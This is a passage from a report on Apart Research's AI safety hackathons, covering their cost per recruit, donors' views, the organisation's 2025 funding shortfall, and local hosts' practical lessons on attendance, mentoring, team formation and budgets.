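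Segerie's count allows a very rough estimate of the cost per new full-time worker. Apart's mid-2023 totals imply about five local sites per jam. If every site had brought in as many people as Paris, a $32,500 jam would have brought in about three, at roughly $10,000 each. If only Paris brought anyone in, the cost would be about $54,000 per person. Some of those people would have joined anyway, which raises both figures. Even so, a jam that brought in one such person would probably have been good value compared with a researcher's annual salary.

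### What donors thought

Of the three people who supported the mid-2023 request, one had an informed opinion and the other two relied heavily on reputation. Araujo had run a hackathon with Apart and said it had solved a real problem for him, because finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work for his organisation. He limited his donation to $5,000, a tenth of what he had available to donate, because he expected to find other projects where his money would make more difference. Sharma wrote that he was mostly deferring to Araujo. Anton Makiievskyi had heard good things about Kran and thought the price was low.

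Ryan Kidd, who runs the AI safety training programme MATS, gave $5,000 towards Apart's funding application from around the turn of 2024 and another $10,000 in 2025. MATS recruits from the same pool of people, so he was well placed to judge Apart's work.

### The 2025 funding crisis

In mid-2025 Apart announced that its money would run out in June. It asked for $954,800 to keep eight full-time staff for a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a past participant who had donated about $300 asked whether Apart had lost a major grant or grown too fast without building up savings.

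Kran replied that the immediate cause was a rejection from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Apart had been confident of getting the money because it had done better than it promised under its previous grant. According to Kran, the person handling the application ranked it second among all those they were considering, but the fund was short of money and couldn't afford a grant of that size. This is Kran's own account of the fund's view, and he gave it while raising money.

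Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support and other funders had followed. Kran replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't withdrawn anything, but that it had provided only a minority of Apart's funding. He found its reluctance to support Apart's growth hard to understand. Apart could get money for specific research projects fairly easily, but for general work on bringing people into the field, it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

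He also accepted some of the blame. Apart had planned its growth assuming that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and it hadn't paid enough attention to its funders' own finances. It might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. He thought Apart should also have spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered their doubts before they decided.

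Kran was bothered by the misunderstanding that "Apart just does hackathons". He wrote that most of the staff's working hours went into the fellowship and related research support, and that Apart's low profile on sites like LessWrong had probably kept important funders from noticing. He has a fair point about the budget, and dividing it by the number of hackathons would not give the cost per event. But Open Philanthropy had twice funded Apart specifically to run hackathons, so it isn't surprising if people thought of Apart that way.

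The appeal raised $135,000 on Manifund, about 14% of its target, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, directed $100,000 of that from a budget Manifund had given him to distribute. He thought hands-on experimentation was probably the best kind of AI safety outreach, and that Apart did it very well. Later that year, he wrote in *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) that he would now give Apart "maybe $50k", though he didn't criticise its results. He had decided to concentrate on research he was unusually well placed to judge and leave projects like Apart to the wider community.

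Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb, gave Apart about $5,000. He praised the leaders' technical knowledge, the number of people Apart reached and its use of conference reviews to get outside feedback. He was less sure that established researchers in machine learning and AI safety had accepted its work, and marked this "mixed?". Leech also noted that several similar organisations for newcomers had trouble getting institutional funding, which suggests that Apart's difficulties weren't entirely its own fault.

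Apart survived in a smaller form. After the campaign, it announced that Kran had become chairman of the board and would serve as interim chief executive while it looked for a replacement. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. By November 2025 Apart had a new chief executive and about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for, and had run five more hackathons since June.

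## What did organisers and local hosts learn about running them?

Apart could run a jam in a dozen cities at once because volunteer hosts in each one found a room, ordered food and kept people company for the weekend. Apart supplied the research questions, speakers, online mentors, judges and prizes. The hosts didn't need a strong background in AI safety, since participants could ask the mentors difficult questions.

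Apart developed the problem cases for the March 2023 governance jam with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, the Centre for the Governance of AI and others, according to its announcement, *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*. A student group could hardly have arranged that for one weekend. Renan Araujo's governance event in Brazil also depended on Apart's material. (This may have been the March jam's São Paulo site, though Araujo remembered it being in April.) In a comment on Apart Research's 2023 funding proposal, Araujo added that sharing the work saved experts' time, because mentors and judges could concentrate on the best projects from all the sites instead of starting again at each one.

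Erin Robertson, the London host, liked being able to offer technical content without putting much effort into mentoring. She and Araujo were both supporting Apart's request for money, but a group in Paris also found that hosting took little work. In *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, a review of the group's first year, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet wrote that they had hosted four jams and only had to book a university room, while Apart paid for the food.

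EffiSciences, their organisation, had also run two hackathons itself, for about 150 students. These cost around €12,000, or about €80 per student, and the organisers thought they had spent too much time and money for the results. Apart at one point allowed its sites $75 per person, so the jams may not have been much cheaper per head, but Apart paid for them and did most of the preparation.

### How many people turned up?

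About half of the people who signed up for a jam finished it. The table includes two accounts from 2026, when the events were called sprints, because few hosts kept such figures earlier. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes the Colombian site, and *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) covers Mérida and Guadalajara.

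| Event | Signed up | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites, September 2022 | 29 | 15 participants | 52% |
| All sites, November 2022 | 147 | about 70 submitted | 48% |
| All sites, December 2022 | 63 | 34 submitted | 54% |
| Budapest, first jam | about 13 | about 10 came | 77% |
| Budapest, second jam | about 45 | about half came | about 50% |
| Bogotá, 2026 | about 60 accepted | 33 came | 55% |
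| Mexico, 2026 | 106 | 65 attended | 61% |

The November and December rows leave out people who came but submitted nothing, so attendance was probably higher than they show. Only about seven people, 54% of those who signed up, stayed for most of the first Budapest weekend, which is much closer to the other figures. Before the September event, Apart asked people to sign up only if they expected to come, and barely half came.

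The Budapest host was surprised that far fewer people came to his second event than to his first. For a Friday start, he recommended asking people on Wednesday to confirm by Thursday evening, because when he had asked earlier, many confirmed and then didn't come. He also suggested asking participants each evening when they would arrive the next day, and each afternoon how long they would stay, because he had once ordered food just before several people left.

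Gelves made a more expensive mistake in Bogotá by paying in advance to feed 40 people through to Sunday. He advised other hosts to accept about 50% more people than they have room for. That may be too few, because he accepted about 60 people for 40 places and 33 came. At that rate, he would have needed to accept about 73 to fill them, although a national election that weekend kept some people away.

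### Working online

Esben Kran came away from the first jam with a list of changes. Apart had used GatherTown, a website where participants move small figures around a map and talk by video to those nearby. Kran thought it worked well as an informal place for teams to work. He recommended making the space a little too small, since a crowded event is more fun than an empty one, and had removed half the chairs just before the opening talks. (The Budapest host recommended the opposite for a real room, because noisy groups disturbed quiet ones.)

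But the organisers hadn't spent enough time checking which online groups needed help. Kran wanted a volunteer in the space at all times. GatherTown was also poor for questions and answers, so Apart moved the talks, requests for help and the search for teammates to Discord, a group chat service. By December, according to *Join the AI testing hackathon*, all the talks and information were on Discord, and participants could work there or in GatherTown.

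The organisers had also failed to record the opening talk. The speaker was presenting in a room while sharing a screen with the online participants, and they couldn't record at the same time. This was a problem because people could join the event late. Apart recorded the talks at the next two jams.

Kran was most positive about the starter code. He later said that, ideally, a participant could run it with two commands, or step through it in an online notebook, and already have a project worth submitting. A small change would then make the project original. He said teams rarely handed in the template with little added. Apart Research reported that participants in December 2022 also particularly praised the starter resources.

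After about two years of these events, Kran advised other organisers to limit theirs to a weekend. In his experience, people given three weeks spent less time on their projects than people given two days. A longer event also put off anyone with only the weekend free, because they expected to lose to teams that could work on weekdays. He thought one day was too short for original research. Some teams had no working code or promising idea on Sunday morning and still won the top prize. Kran gave no figures to support these claims, but he had seen more of these events than anyone else.

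### Helping beginners

Many of the people at the Budapest site were students who knew nothing about AI safety, and the host found that they wouldn't ask questions on Discord. He suggested that hosts visit each group about twice a day and again at lunch. A host who couldn't answer a question could help the group word it and post it for Apart's mentors.

Forty hours of unstructured work can also be daunting, so the host proposed smaller steps. Teams would read the starter material and think of three to five ideas, choose one, write a short proposal and present it for comments, show their half-finished work to the other teams, and present the result at the end. He was happy for teams to skip steps, since some would rather work until the deadline.

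He had noticed two common problems within groups. Experienced members could leave beginners behind without realising it, so he asked people on the sign-up form whether they wanted to work with other newcomers or with people they could learn from. One person could also dominate the discussion, in which case he recommended talking to members individually. He wanted each group to have someone who knew a little about the field and was good at including others.

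Kran found it better to match people by their ideas than by their backgrounds, and to let them share those ideas online before the event. Gelves hadn't published a list of who was coming or what they wanted to work on, so forming teams on Friday was confusing. One of the strongest participants dropped out partly because he couldn't tell who would make a good teammate. Technical teams in Bogotá also told Gelves they needed more in-person help because the best technical mentors were available only online.

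Some events were too hard for the people who came. Seven members of one student group took part in the Code Red Hackathon in March 2024, where METR was paying for tests of AI models. They had put up posters, but no one else came. Two of them tried to build a working test but gave up and went back to writing specifications. Two members then stayed up to try out another team's test, and a third joined them at 3 a.m. By 4:30 they had realised they didn't have the skills to do it well. They still enjoyed discussing ideas, but their enthusiasm faded after the weekend. When Apart held another event in late May, two weeks after its previous one, most members didn't expect to take much part, according to the group's log, *Session 13*.

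That is only one group, but other organisers had similar trouble. In the *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*, the organisers of an event for 40 students wrote that they should have explained more clearly how difficult the challenges were. In Mexico, Montalvo and colleagues held a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day and found that many participants expected to build a product. The mentors then had time to steer them towards a research question.

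### People or projects?

The Budapest host thought the main benefit of a jam was getting a few people excited enough to study AI safety seriously afterwards, so he didn't mind if their first project was naive. Apart cared more about the reports. It wanted pilot research that had value on its own, and it used the results to choose whom to help next.

The Paris jams offer some support for the host's view. Dana and colleagues mostly brought students who already knew about AI risks and had some technical training. Their teams won three prizes at the four jams, including a first place, but by mid-2023 none had finished and published its project, though a few months may not have been long enough. One of the organisers later credited the events with bringing people into full-time work, so the weekends seem to have been useful even without published papers.

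A host who wants strong reports may need to select participants. Gelves asked every applicant what problem they would work on and how they would start, and favoured those who had already engaged with the field. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects ranked in the top fifth of the 216 submissions worldwide, compared with about two expected by chance. The Mexican sites produced 19 projects, mostly by students with little or no knowledge of AI safety. One ranked in the top fifth and four in the top half.

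Montalvo and colleagues called their result notable and concluded that experience mattered less than they had expected. But an average set of 19 projects would have about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. The comparison with Bogotá suggests that preparation mattered a lot, though the two countries also had different mentors. One Mexican team did earn a place in Apart's fellowship.

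Apart Research intended most participants to leave its programme after the weekend, and said in its 2025 appeal that it preferred to concentrate its help on the most promising people and projects. Everyone else depended on the local host for a next step. The Budapest host warned against assuming that people who had enjoyed a jam would sign up for the next course. He planned to email participants within a day or two and interview the first-timers, but admitted that he hadn't done this well so far and had twice forgotten to hand out the feedback form.

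Lack of time was a large part of the problem. Gelves organised the Bogotá site alongside a full-time job and thought his limited hours held it back more than a lack of money or talent did. Apart handled the intellectual preparation for hosts, but they still lacked time for the work in the months afterwards.

### Paying for a site

Apart initially gave local sites up to $75 per person. It later stopped offering hosts virtual payment cards and advised them to apply for their own funding. The change probably came by mid-2023, since Apart's funding proposal from then included no money for food or rooms at local sites. The Budapest host assumed that groups would now add the cost to their general grant applications, though he hadn't checked this with Apart. The change presumably made hosting harder for new groups without a funder.

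He suggested asking other youth organisations to lend a room, and replacing restaurant dinners with sandwiches. Later accounts show how much these choices affect spending. The Mexican sites had free rooms and spent about $35 per person over three days. In Bogotá, where Apart again paid most of the bill, seven meals and snacks cost about $48 per person, and the rented house added only $16. Gelves also spent about $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which brought in one application. Nearly all his applicants came through professors and online community groups he had contacted directly.

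### A safety track at a general hackathon

Georgia Tech's AI safety student group tried to reach newcomers by adding a track on AI evaluations to the university's main AI hackathon, which had about 350 participants, instead of holding its own event. Apart supported the track, and one of its researchers gave a workshop. Yixiong, the group's co-director, wrote that 16 teams with about 50 members entered it. Only six of the projects were solid and relevant. Participants could enter the same project in several tracks, so some teams probably submitted to this one because it took no extra work.

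Yixiong estimated that about 100 people had engaged with AI safety at least a little, and that about 20 had engaged more seriously. A standalone event would probably have attracted fewer people who had never considered the subject. But the group had to compete with other tracks for attention, and many participants preferred tools they already knew. The main organisers never really tried to understand the track and seemed to find it a chore, although Yixiong accepted that both sides were probably at fault.

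The group had offered mentors in person and online, and shown remote talks on a screen at the venue. Yixiong thought a stronger physical presence could have doubled the number of solid projects. He wished the group had set up a table at check-in, when everyone was there and most teams hadn't yet chosen a topic. For its next event, the group was considering another track at a general hackathon and a standalone hackathon as an Apart site.
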